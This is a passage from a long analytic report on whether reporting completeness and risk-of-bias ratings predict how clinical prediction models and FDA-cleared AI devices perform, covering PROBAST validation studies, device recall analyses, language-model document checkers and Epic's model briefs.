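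It takes little effort to produce a misleading result that passes a reporting check. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.78, and the estimate varies with a standard deviation of 0.03 depending on which patients are in the test set. A researcher who tries 20 random splits and keeps the best will report an AUC of about 0.84 on average. The paper can describe that split accurately, give a confidence interval and satisfy the checklist item on performance. It is misleading only because it omits the other 19 splits.

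White and colleagues want authors to disclose how many models they fitted, and to publish protocols, data and code. A checker can prompt authors for the number of models, but it can't confirm their answer. Shared code helps less here than it does with leakage, since a researcher can delete the failed attempts before sharing it. A protocol dated before the analysis is harder to get around, because a reader can compare the plan with the paper. The pattern appears only across many papers, so an editor can't use it as grounds for suspecting a particular model with an AUC of 0.81.

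### Sound methods that papers leave out

Comparisons with protocols have also shown the opposite problem. In 2004, Soares, Daniels and colleagues published *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, in which they examined more than 50 trials run by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, an American network for cancer research. They compared the published reports with the trial protocols:

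| Method | Trials that used it | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing the next treatment from staff enrolling patients | 100% | 42% |
| Analysing patients in the groups to which they were assigned | 83% | 69% |
| Calculating the sample size in advance | 76% | 16% |

A perfect checker would have marked most of these papers as not reporting a sample size calculation, although most of the trials had one. In 2012, Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues extended the comparison to 429 trials from eight American cancer research groups and also found that the methods were much better than the papers suggested.

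These networks have experienced statisticians and standard procedures, so their trials may be unusually sound. In 2005, Pildal, Chan and colleagues studied a more ordinary group of 102 trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved. For 96 of them, the paper did not make clear whether staff could have known the next patient's treatment in advance. The protocol described adequate concealment for 15 of these 96 trials, but for 80 it was also unclear.

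The same Danish trials revealed misstatements. In a 2004 paper in JAMA, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that 62% had at least one primary outcome that the researchers had changed, added or dropped between the protocol and publication. A paper that presents a substituted outcome as the original one can satisfy a reporting item on outcomes, and only the protocol reveals the change. (Protocols have their own weakness, which is that they record what researchers planned and staff may not have followed the plan.)

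No comparable study seems to exist for clinical prediction models, partly because so few of them have a protocol. The results from trials still suggest that a low adherence score is weak evidence of bad conduct. Suppose 80 out of 100 studies used a sound method. If 42% of those 80 report it, as in the figures for concealment, and none of the other 20 claim to have used it, about 66 papers will not mention the method. About 46 of those 66 studies, or 70%, will have used it anyway. The omission should therefore lower an editor's estimate of the chance that a study used the method only slightly, from 80% to 70%.

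Better reporting changes the calculation. If 90% of the sound studies reported the method, only 28 papers would omit it, and eight of those studies (29%) would have used it. An omission would then be a serious warning. Routine checks before publication could improve a field's reporting in this way, but the warning would lose its value if authors who had not used the method wrote that they had.

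## Whether study quality predicts performance in new patients

No one appears to have tested whether a paper's adherence score predicts how well its model performs in new patients. In the nearest evidence, two research teams compared PROBAST risk-of-bias ratings of the studies behind published models with the models' results in later external validations. Both found that models from low-risk studies lost less of their ability to rank patients. But these ratings depend only partly on reporting, and in the larger comparison 95% of the models received the same rating.

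### Measuring the loss

A model usually ranks patients better in the data used to build it than in new data. One reason is overfitting, in which a model partly learns chance patterns in a small sample. Both teams expressed the change as a share of the model's advantage over chance:

change in discrimination = (validation AUC − development AUC) ÷ (development AUC − 0.5)

The formula subtracts 0.5 because that is the AUC expected by chance. If the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the model has lost 0.10 of its 0.20 advantage over chance, a change of −50%. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would be a change of −25%.

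### Results for cardiovascular and brain injury models

Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, used a registry of cardiovascular models published between 1990 and early 2015. The full PROBAST took up to an hour per model and required expert knowledge, so they chose six of its 20 questions, which a trained research assistant could answer in about 15 minutes. The questions cover these points:

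- how the researchers assessed the outcome
- whether they had enough cases for the number of predictors
- how they handled continuous predictors, such as age
- how they handled missing data
- whether they chose predictors by testing each one separately
- whether they corrected for overfitting

A single failure was enough for a high-risk rating. The team also assessed 102 of the models with the full tool and gave 98 of them a high-risk rating. The short form identified 96 of those 98 and rated none of the other four high risk.

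Of the 1,382 models in the registry, 556 had at least one external validation. The team found both AUCs for 1,147 validations and left out another 699 because at least one AUC was missing.

The other team used the full PROBAST to study 18 models that predict recovery after moderate or severe traumatic brain injury, and 245 validations of those models. The last column of the table shows what each result would mean for a model with a development AUC of 0.80.

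| Models | Risk of bias | Validations | Median change in discrimination | AUC in new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | Low | 28 | −0.9% | 0.797 |
| Cardiovascular | High | 1,113 | −11.7% | 0.765 |
| Brain injury | Low | 149 | +8% | 0.824 |
| Brain injury | High | 45 | −18% | 0.746 |

Other differences between the models do not seem to explain the cardiovascular result. Venema and colleagues adjusted for many of them, including sample size, how closely the new patients resembled the original ones, and whether the same people ran both studies. After adjustment, the gap between low-risk and high-risk models was 16.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 27.6). For a model that started with an AUC of 0.80, that is a difference of about 0.05.

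In the same analysis, models lost another 1.2 points for each year between development and validation. A gap of 14 years therefore had about the same estimated effect as a high-risk rating. A hospital can work out a model's age from the date on the paper.

### A small loss does not mean a good model

Both teams measured how far the AUC fell, not how high it remained. Suppose a carelessly developed model has a published AUC of 0.86 that falls to 0.81 in new patients, while a carefully developed model has a published AUC of 0.74 that stays the same. The first model lost 14% of its advantage over chance but still ranks patients better. A risk-of-bias rating is therefore more useful for deciding how far to trust a published AUC than for choosing between models.

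The measure may also favour careful developers automatically. Suppose two teams build the same model and get an AUC of 0.80 in their own data. One team corrects for overfitting and publishes 0.77, and the other publishes 0.80. If the model reaches 0.765 in new patients, the first team's version has lost about 2% and the second team's almost 12%. This could explain part of the cardiovascular result wherever the registry recorded the corrected figure. The correction still helps readers, because it brings the published AUC closer to the one they will get in new patients.

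Neither team could relate risk of bias to calibration, because too few papers reported calibration in a comparable way. This gap is important because Venema and colleagues suggest that flaws in development might affect a model's calibration more than its ranking of patients.

The wider project behind the cardiovascular study did measure calibration. Its final report, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, describes 158 validations that the researchers ran themselves on data from clinical trials. The average error in predicted risk was typically half the average risk, so a group with an average risk of 10% would typically have an average error of about five percentage points.

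The researchers then asked whether using the models would lead to better treatment decisions than a simple policy such as treating everyone or no one. The answer depends on the threshold, the predicted risk at which a doctor starts treatment. They tried three thresholds, and the model was at least as good as the simple policy at all three in only 22 of 132 evaluations (17%). *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models*, which covers the same set of 158 validations, found that adjusting a model to the new patients made bad decisions much less likely. Because these problems are so common, a hospital has good reason to test any model on its own patients and adjust it to them, whatever the rating of the original study.

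### Low-risk models are rare

The favourable results come from very few models. In the cardiovascular study, only 20 of the 556 models had a low-risk rating, and they accounted for only 28 of the 1,147 validations. In the brain injury study, the low-risk group consisted of four models from two development papers. One of those papers presented the IMPACT models, which other researchers had validated 127 times. The +8% may therefore reflect the performance of the IMPACT models more than the effect of careful methods in general.

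An AUC can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. A model can rank patients aged 20 to 90 more easily than patients who are all about 60, so its AUC will be higher in the more varied group. Clinical trials tend to admit a narrower range of patients than hospitals treat. In the brain injury study, models built on ordinary patients and tested on trial participants lost about 18 points more than models tested in the same kind of study. The team adjusted for this but had too few models to adjust for much else. After adjustment, high-risk models still did 32 points worse than low-risk ones.

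The high-risk rating has the opposite problem, because almost every model gets it:

| Cardiovascular validations | Worst quarter lost at least | Median change | Best quarter gained at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 32.4% | −10.7% | 2.8% |
| High-risk models | 33.3% | −11.7% | 2.6% |
| Low-risk models | 6.2% | −0.9% | 4.2% |

The first two rows are nearly the same. A hospital that knew only that someone had validated a cardiovascular model would expect a loss of about 11%, and a high-risk rating would change that expectation by one percentage point. A low-risk rating would change it much more, but fewer than one in 25 models are rated low-risk.

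Counting a study's flaws might predict performance better than a single label. Venema and colleagues found that high-risk models with fewer failures on the six questions generally lost less performance, although they describe this analysis as preliminary. The updated tool, PROBAST+AI, may also produce more varied ratings, because Moons and colleagues tell assessors that one unfavourable answer need not mean a poor rating for that whole part of the study. The tool also rates a model's development, the subject of the results above, separately from its evaluation, so assessors can show whether the flaws lie in how the model was built or in how it was tested.

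### Agreement between raters

When pairs of reviewers applied the full PROBAST to the 102 cardiovascular models, they agreed on 90% of the overall ratings. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.33. Kappa was low because nearly every model was rated high risk, which makes chance agreement likely. If each reviewer gives that rating to 92% of models, they will agree on about 85% by chance, and 90% is only a third of the way from 85% to 100%.

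Experts who rated covid-19 models in pairs probably agreed about as often as the cardiovascular reviewers did. The covid-19 experts' score of 0.82 for studies that developed models looks far better, but it comes from a version of kappa that allows for lopsided ratings. On that version, the cardiovascular reviewers' 90% agreement would score about 0.80.

Reviewers can therefore agree on the overall rating while disagreeing about which few models deserve a better one. They also disagree about the reasons for their ratings. In the cardiovascular study, agreement on individual questions ranged from 49% to 97%, which would be a serious problem for any score that counts flaws. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023), which gathered ratings from 139 systematic reviews, found kappas of 0.04 to 0.26 for the four parts of PROBAST. It also found little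 change in risk of bias over time, possibly because a tool that rates nearly everything as high risk cannot register modest improvements.

### How missing information affects the rating

Reporting affects these ratings because assessors usually have only the paper to go on. PROBAST lets them answer "no information", and a study with no visible flaws but important gaps in its reporting gets an "unclear" rating. A sound study can therefore miss a low-risk rating because the paper left something out. In *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, which covers cancer models, assessors could not tell whether 18 of 152 models (11.8%) used a suitable data source.

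Some evidence links missing information to worse results. In the brain injury study, models with an unclear rating did 13 points worse than low-risk models but better than high-risk ones. The unclear group included the widely tested CRASH models, whose developers had not reported key details. In the cardiovascular study, the median change for unclear models was −13.3%, about the same as for high-risk ones, but this is based on only six validations. The low-risk cardiovascular studies also reported calibration more often than the high-risk ones (75% against 47%), so careful methods and fuller reporting went together on at least one item.

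On other items, full disclosure can make the rating worse. An assessor can rate the study in the earlier example as high risk if the paper discloses the 400 dropped patients, but may have to rate it "unclear" if the paper doesn't mention them. An adherence score would instead rank the paper that discloses them higher.

For example, *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* assessed 63 validations of ADNEX, a diagnostic model. Average adherence to the TRIPOD reporting guideline was 61%, which is fairly high for this literature, but the review rated 57 validations (90%) as having a high risk of bias. In 43, the choice of participants created a high risk of bias, mostly because researchers had excluded patients with incomplete data. The assessors could identify these exclusions because the papers reported them.

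### Why an adherence score might not predict performance

Suppose that reporting predicts performance only because well-reported studies are more likely to be sound. Take two groups of papers, one with full reporting, in which 10% of studies have a low risk of bias, and one with poor reporting, in which 2% do. If low-risk models lose 1% of their advantage on average and high-risk models lose 12%, the expected losses are:

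- full reporting: (0.10 × 1%) + (0.90 × 12%) = 10.9%
- poor reporting: (0.02 × 1%) + (0.98 × 12%) = 11.8%

For models that started at an AUC of 0.80, the two groups would differ by less than 0.003. Low-risk studies are five times as common among the well-reported papers, but still too rare to affect the average much. The percentages are invented, though the losses are close to the cardiovascular medians.

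*Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies*, which scored papers on 170 models, found no association between completeness of reporting and sample size, prospective design or the journal's impact factor. The lack of association with sample size matters most, because a completeness score that does not vary with sample size is unlikely to show which models are overfitted.

A model's performance also depends on where people use it, which its developers cannot report in advance. *Empirical evidence of the impact of study characteristics* (Damen, Debray and colleagues, 2019) examined 224 validations from ten systematic reviews, each covering a model with at least ten validations. Results for the same model varied mainly with the mix of patients, the design of the validation study, the definition of the outcome, and whether researchers had substituted one predictor for another. AUCs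 were higher when the new study admitted the same range of patients as the original rather than a narrower one, a difference comparable to 0.74 versus 0.70.

These results suggest a different use for full reporting. If a paper gives its eligibility criteria and defines its predictors and outcome, a hospital can compare them with its own patients and records before trying the model. A total score does not help with this, because a paper can score 80% and still omit a definition the hospital needs.

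### Machine learning models

All 18 brain injury models used regression, and the cardiovascular models date from 2015 or earlier, when regression was the usual method. No one seems to have repeated either analysis for machine learning models. The effect could be larger for these models, because flexible models overfit more easily. It could also be smaller, because machine learning researchers commonly hold back data for testing, so the AUC they publish may already account for some of the loss.

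A high-risk rating might be slightly more informative for the machine learning models in the cancer review, because 84% of them had a high risk of bias in their development, compared with 95% of the cardiovascular models. Even so, most of the cancer models would receive the same rating.

The preprint *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026) comes closest to testing reporting directly. It covers 100 medical imaging studies that gave an AUC for both internal and external data. AUC fell by a median of about 0.09 from internal to external data. The researchers recorded 13 features of each study. Some describe the study itself, such as the number of training images. Others partly measure reporting, such as whether the paper gave the patients' age, sex or ethnicity, or described how the images were standardized. The researchers then trained a model to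 predict the fall in AUC from these features.

The program's predictions were worse than guessing the average fall for every study. On R², a measure that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average, it scored −0.34 with three features and −0.61 with all 13. The researchers added the two reporting features last, and these made the predictions worse.

This fits the argument that reporting is a poor guide to performance, but the preprint is weak evidence for it. The researchers found exactly 100 records and kept every one, which is hard to believe for a systematic search in a field this large. A program trained on so few studies can easily overfit, so its failure does not show that a simpler analysis would also fail. The researchers attribute the result to inadequate reporting, but their data cannot distinguish that explanation from a poor choice of features or method. They also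 did not calculate adherence to any guideline.

### Automated ratings of risk of bias

If risk of bias is a better guide than reporting, software could try to rate it directly. No one appears to have published a test of a language model on PROBAST. The nearest evidence comes from randomised trials, which researchers rate with a tool called RoB 2. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-o3's ratings of 50 trials with those of its own panel and of the researchers who had originally reviewed them.

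ChatGPT-o3 identified 46% of the high-risk trials and wrongly flagged 31% of the others. If 20 of 100 trials were high risk, it would flag about nine of those and 25 of the rest, so roughly three in four flags would be wrong. Its median kappa was 0.33 with the panel and 0.14 with the original reviewers. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the software may help human assessors but should not replace them. An older model, ChatGPT-4o, reached a kappa of 0.51 with human reviewers on a different set of trials but also missed nearly half of the high-risk ones. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025) tested four language models on studies closer in design to prediction research, but used only ten papers.

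The six-question short form may suit software better than the full PROBAST because several of its questions have fairly factual answers. A language model can look for the number of cases, divide it by the number of predictors, and check whether the paper reports a correction for overfitting. Its answers would still depend on what the paper discloses, and small samples are easier to detect than badly measured outcomes.

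Researchers could also use existing data to run the missing test of whether adherence scores predict performance in new patients. The cardiovascular registry links 556 models to their later validations, so they could run an automated checker on the papers that introduced the models and compare the scores with the changes in AUC. This would cost about $330 at 60 cents per paper, the rate for the most expensive model in the PRISMA test. They would first have to measure the checker's errors on a sample scored by hand. They would also have to adjust for each model's age, because newer papers may report more fully and their models have had less time to become outdated. The result would apply mainly to regression models from before 2015, so machine learning models would need a separate registry.

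## Whether missing evidence predicts device recalls

A model that ranks patients poorly does not always harm them, and direct records of harm from clinical AI are scarce, so researchers have mostly studied recalls. In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or removes a product already on the market, and the FDA keeps a public record. Two teams have tested whether recalls are more common among AI devices whose public documents report no clinical study. One found a clear association, and the other a weaker, less certain one. Their results concern only whether a study was reported, because neither team scored the documents against a reporting guideline such as TRIPOD+AI, which has dozens of items.

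### How devices reach the market without a clinical study

The FDA classifies devices by risk. High-risk devices, such as implantable pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial. Most moderate-risk devices, including nearly all AI products, go through the 510(k) route, which requires only a comparison with a similar device already on sale, called the predicate. The maker of software that marks possible fractures on X-rays might compare it with an older program on stored images, without testing it on new patients.

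*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 877 of 903 AI devices (97%) had taken this route. The predicate does not have to use AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that about a third of the predicates for devices authorized in 2024 were conventional products. FDA rules also allow a voluntarily recalled device to serve as a predicate.

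The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most of these devices. The summaries average 11 pages, while full submissions often run to hundreds (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*). Researchers who study recalls rely on the summaries, much as reviewers of prediction models rely on papers.

### Two analyses of largely the same devices

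Lee and colleagues compared devices with and without reported validation. Ren and colleagues, in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the data that Windecker's team had compiled. Both studies started from the FDA's public list of AI devices, so their results are not independent.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
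| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Group of interest | No validation reported | No information on whether a clinical study took place |
| Outcome | Any recall by November 2024 | Time from authorization to recall, up to August 2024 |
| Result | Odds ratio 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

An odds ratio compares the odds that a device has been recalled at all. A hazard ratio compares how quickly recalls occur, which allows for the fact that a device cleared last month has had little time to fail. Recalls are uncommon enough here that readers can roughly compare the two ratios. (Lee and colleagues also counted 182 recall events, because one device can have several recalls, but their odds ratio concerns devices.)

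The interval around 1.39 includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still reported an association because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, a lower threshold than usual. This allows up to a 20% chance that missing information makes no difference or is associated with fewer recalls.

The raw figures from the two studies are closer than these results suggest:

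| What the public documents state | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical study took place | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study took place | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Nothing either way | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Combining the last two rows gives an odds ratio of about 3.1, close to the 2.8 that Lee and colleagues found. The published results therefore differ mainly because the studies used different statistical models.

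Lee's team adjusted for the type of company, the specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Ren's team included more than 30 characteristics, among them whether the product contained hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, such as scanners, and 2.1% of software-only devices. If makers of hardware report clinical studies less often, part of the 2.8 figure reflects mechanical and electrical faults.

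The model used by Ren and colleagues may instead underestimate the association. It pulls weak associations towards 1, which is sensible with 43 recalls and so many characteristics but can hide a modest effect. It also adjusts for malfunction reports and safety notices. If a poorly tested device malfunctions, hospitals report the problem, and the manufacturer then recalls it, adjusting for the reports removes part of the effect of poor testing. The true ratio probably lies between 1.39 and 2.8, although the data do not rule out no effect.

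Some TRIPOD+AI items give credit for disclosing an absence. A checker that did the same would pass the 218 devices whose manufacturers stated that they had done no study, and flag the 180 whose documents did not mention the subject. The two groups had almost the same raw recall rate. To pick out devices with more recalls, a checker would have to flag a missing study even when the manufacturer discloses it.

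### An automated reading of the summaries

Li and colleagues have come closest to testing an automated document check against harm. They had the language model GPT-4.1 read 1,227 FDA summaries and record, among other details, whether each mentioned a clinical validation study. They then linked the answers to adverse event reports, which manufacturers and others send to the FDA about malfunctions, injuries and deaths.

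GPT-4.1 found reports of clinical testing in 54% of the summaries. Devices without reported testing had first adverse event reports at about 2.3 times the rate of devices with it (hazard ratio for reported testing 0.43, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.75).

On a sample of 78 devices, the language model's answers about clinical testing matched human annotations 81% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple keyword search. If the model's errors are unrelated to which devices later malfunction, they usually weaken the measured association, so the real one could be stronger.

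A breakdown by type of problem gives more reason for doubt. The hazard ratio was 0.39 for software problems and 0.48 for hardware problems. Testing an algorithm on patients should reveal bad predictions, but it is unlikely to stop an ultrasound probe from breaking. The similar ratios suggest that devices with clinical testing differ from the others in ways that have little to do with the testing. This isn't conclusive, because a clinical study of a whole machine can reveal hardware faults too. Li and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

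The strongest predictor was the record of the predicate, the older device to which a new one is compared. Devices whose predicate had an adverse event report had about nine times the rate of first reports of those whose predicate had none. A new scanner may share parts, software and a manufacturer with its predicate, so the predicate's problems are likely to recur. GPT-4.1 extracted the predicate's identification number correctly 98% of the time, and a program could use the number to look up the predicate's record. Hospitals might learn more from this check than from one that measures how complete the summary is.

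### How much a flag would tell a hospital

Suppose that manufacturers eventually recall 4% of devices with a reported clinical study. If the odds ratio for devices without one is 2.8, their recall risk is about 10%:

- odds with a reported study: 4 ÷ 96 = 0.042
- odds without one: 0.042 × 2.8 = 0.117
- risk without one: 0.117 ÷ 1.117 = 10.4%

Roughly nine in ten flagged devices would never be recalled. The 4% is illustrative, but the counts from Ren and colleagues give a similar picture and allow a comparison with other simple flags:

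| Flag | Devices flagged (of 903) | Recalled devices caught (of 43) | Share of flagged devices recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical study reported | 398 | 30 | 7.5% |
| Contains hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |
| Has an adverse event report or a European safety notice | 77 | 21 | 27.3% |

Checking whether a device contains hardware is more useful for predicting recalls than checking whether its summary reports a clinical study, because it catches almost as many recalled devices with far fewer flags. Reports from hospitals and manufacturers are even more useful, but the table may overstate how well they predict recalls, since some could have followed the recall or announced the same fault in another country.

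A hospital can use the flag for missing studies before anyone has installed the device, which is an advantage over reports of problems. A sensible response to the flag would be to ask the manufacturer for unpublished results or run a local test. Rejecting all 398 flagged devices would rule out 44% of the market to avoid 30 recalls, some of which a software update would have fixed.

### What recalls measure

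Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies is "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The association fits that explanation, but many recalls have causes that a clinical study of an algorithm would not have uncovered.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons for 113 recalls of 40 AI devices. In two cases, lubricating grease caused spots or lines on head scans. Other manufacturers recalled devices because a battery ran down too soon, a probe handle could crack or a scanner was loud enough to damage hearing. Software problems caused 75% of the recalls, but many were ordinary faults such as flipped images or a failure to start promptly. One recall was for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, which is much closer to what a validation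 study measures.

Adverse event reports have the same weakness. Li and colleagues describe a report on an AI-enabled device in which a 78-year-old stroke patient vomited, stopped breathing and died during an MRI scan. The report mentions the head coil and the position of the surveillance camera, which kept staff from noticing the patient's distress. Nothing quoted from the report implicates the AI. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine learning devices, of which only 16% described actual harm.

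Recalls also depend on how many people use a device and how closely they monitor it. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. After adjustment, their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Lee's team suggests that investors may press these companies to launch products quickly. Another possibility is that large companies sell to more hospitals, so users find faults sooner. The analysis did not adjust for sales or use. A little-used program from a start-up could perform badly for years without a recall.

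A much larger study shows how misleading recall rates can be. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices of all kinds. Those with premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial, had 2.7 times the recall rate of those cleared through 510(k). This is more likely because premarket approval is for the riskiest products, which also get more scrutiny after they go on sale, than because trials make devices less safe. AI devices differ less from one another in risk, but they still range from image-sorting software to implants.

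Some failures never lead to a recall. Companies can fix software with an update that they do not label a recall, and the count by Lee and colleagues leaves out such updates. If a model misses a patient's disease, the doctor may have no reason to suspect the software. Recalls also do not cover the many models that hospitals run without any FDA review.

A manufacturer may have done a study that the summary does not mention, just as many cancer trials used sound methods that their papers did not mention. Some tested devices are therefore probably grouped with untested ones, which makes it harder to find out whether testing prevents recalls.

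### Transparency scores for device summaries

Recording only whether a summary reports a study is far cruder than scoring adherence to a guideline. Lin and colleagues found sample sizes from 5 to 374,160, and a study of either size would count as evidence. Several teams have graded the summaries in more detail, but none appears to have tested whether devices with higher-graded summaries have fewer recalls.

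The AI Characteristics Transparency Reporting score covers 17 categories of information about a model's development and performance. It averaged 3.3 out of 17 across 1,012 summaries and rose by less than one point after the FDA issued principles for good machine learning practice in 2021.

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), Salih, Díaz and colleagues graded summaries from 2021 to 2025 on six principles. Software searched for relevant keywords, and seven researchers then judged whether the passages it found contained real evidence. Of 519 summaries, 57.6% had evidence of robustness, such as tests on noisy data, but only 8.3% had evidence of traceability, which includes data provenance. None covered all six principles, and the year of clearance made no significant difference to whether a summary covered at least three.

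Salih and colleagues report that 25% of the 519 summaries had no evidence on any principle, but they had already excluded 586 others for containing no relevant evidence. Including those would raise the share to about 65%.

A small comparison is possible with the figures from Windecker and colleagues, who recorded how much detail manufacturers gave about their clinical studies:

| Detail given | Recalled devices with a study (13) | Other devices with a study (492) |
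|---|---|---|
| Study design | 5 (38%) | 241 (49%) |
| Results or data by sex | 1 (8%) | 144 (29%) |
| Results or data by age | 2 (15%) | 115 (23%) |

The recalled devices had less detail on all three, as one would expect if fuller reporting went with safer devices. But only 13 devices were recalled, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

A larger test would also have to account for how long each device has been on sale. Lin and colleagues found that 19% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had a bias assessment, compared with 3% of older ones. The newer devices also had fewer adverse events (2% against 7%), but they had been on sale for less time. Without an adjustment for this difference, assessing bias could appear to prevent adverse events.

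The AUC of 0.96 that *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) reports for predicting recalls from device records is probably much too high. Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa trained a program on details such as the manufacturer, the number of predicates and the number of patients in clinical trials, then tested it on 261 held-back devices. The records of recalled devices came from the dataset compiled by Lee's team, while the others came from a separate FDA dataset with a different structure. A language model then filled in missing values, mostly for the recalled devices. The program could therefore score well by recognizing where a record came from. Testing on the held-back devices cannot reveal such leakage, because their records were assembled in the same way.

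### How few devices have evidence on patients' health

Recalls would matter less as a substitute for data on patient outcomes if more manufacturers collected that data. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for such evidence on all 1,357 AI devices authorized by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, although they class four of the trials as retrospective in their breakdown. Twelve had posted results. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome, and only three assessed patient outcomes.

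These counts are minimums because the team found trials through links on the FDA's pages, which missed unregistered studies and any trial without a link. Lin and colleagues searched the medical literature by device name and found peer-reviewed research on 272 of 691 devices (39%), though few of those devices had been tested in a randomised trial.

Three devices are far too few to show whether better-documented products benefit patients more. A more realistic test of reporting itself would use the 272 devices with published research. An automated checker could score their papers, and researchers could compare the scores with later recalls. But at the 5.8% recall rate that Lin's team found, only about 16 of the 272 would have been recalled. Even if the same proportions held for all 1,357 devices, only about 31 devices with published research would have been recalled, which is very few for an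 analysis that must also account for hardware, the manufacturer and time on the market.

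## Documentation and performance of models used in hospitals

Clinicians often encounter prediction models that are built into the hospital's health-record software and that no journal article describes. The largest American supplier of this software, Epic Systems, had about 42% of the acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic trains its own models on data from a few hospitals and offers them to its other customers. It describes each model in a "model brief" on a website for customers, so a program that checks published papers will not find these descriptions.

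### What Epic's documents disclose

In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) obtained the briefs and scored them by hand. They gathered 15 sets of recommendations for documenting models, including TRIPOD and CONSORT-AI, and merged the overlapping requests into 220 items. They chose the 12 Epic models used by the most customers in March 2021, which predicted outcomes including sepsis, falls, readmission and missed appointments. Four reviewers read every brief, and a fifth person settled their disagreements.

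The median brief reported 39% of the items that applied to it, and the range was narrow, from 31% to 47%. The briefs almost always covered the basics and mostly left out evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere:

| Item | Briefs that reported it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| AUC | 12 |
| Internal validation | 12 |
| Intended clinical use | 12 |
| Handling of missing data | 6 |
| External validation | 4 |
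| Performance in subgroups of patients | 4 |
| Guidance on fitting the model into clinical work | 4 |
| Confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty | 0 |
| Calibration plot | 0 |

The briefs generally reported little on fairness. Only four broke down the data or the results by sex, and six by age. They also rarely included measures of usefulness. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021), a university news article about the research, adds that almost none of the briefs weighed the benefit of early warnings against the harm of false alarms.

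The 39% is probably an overestimate, because Lu and colleagues told reviewers to give credit when in doubt. One item asks how the developers tested the model in a new setting before deployment, and a brief could satisfy it by telling customers to contact a support representative. But nobody would expect a vendor to satisfy all 220 items. Many of them are performance measures that largely duplicate one another, and leaving those out raises the median to 43%.

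The choice of checklist affects the scores far more. The same 12 briefs averaged 74% on Model Facts Labels (a short template for clinicians), 52% on TRIPOD, and 18% on the ML Test Score, which engineers use to judge whether a model is ready to run and be monitored. The combined list has 104 items on how developers build a model and only 19 on monitoring it afterwards.

A hospital with access to the briefs could have a language model score them in minutes, but no one seems to have tested this on vendor documents. The human reviewers agreed on only 76% of their judgments, partly because they had to decide whether items written for research studies applied to a product brief. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify the results. Lu and colleagues could not publish the passages behind their judgments because Epic holds the copyright.

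### How the models perform in other hospitals

Hospitals have published papers on some of these models, testing the software after Epic released it. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), at Northwell Health in New York, found 22 such studies for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The studies covered seven Epic models and more than 2.3 million patients. Four of the seven are among the 12 widely used models that Lu and colleagues examined. For the other eight of those 12, Patel and Crusco's team found no peer-reviewed external validation that reported an AUC.

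Patel and colleagues pooled the results for five models. None had an average AUC above 0.79, and all five averages were below the figures in Epic's documents. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, they report that Epic's confidence intervals lay entirely above their own, although the two readmission intervals meet at 0.73 after rounding.

Epic reports an AUC of 0.89 for its end-of-life model, which predicts death, while the pooled AUC from three studies is 0.76. Differences between the patients studied may explain part of this gap. Two of the studies included only people with cancer, who are harder to rank by risk because they are more alike, and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered adults aged 65 or older and found an AUC of 0.82, about half as far below Epic's figure as the pooled result. Publication bias could make the gap look smaller than it is, since hospitals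 may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

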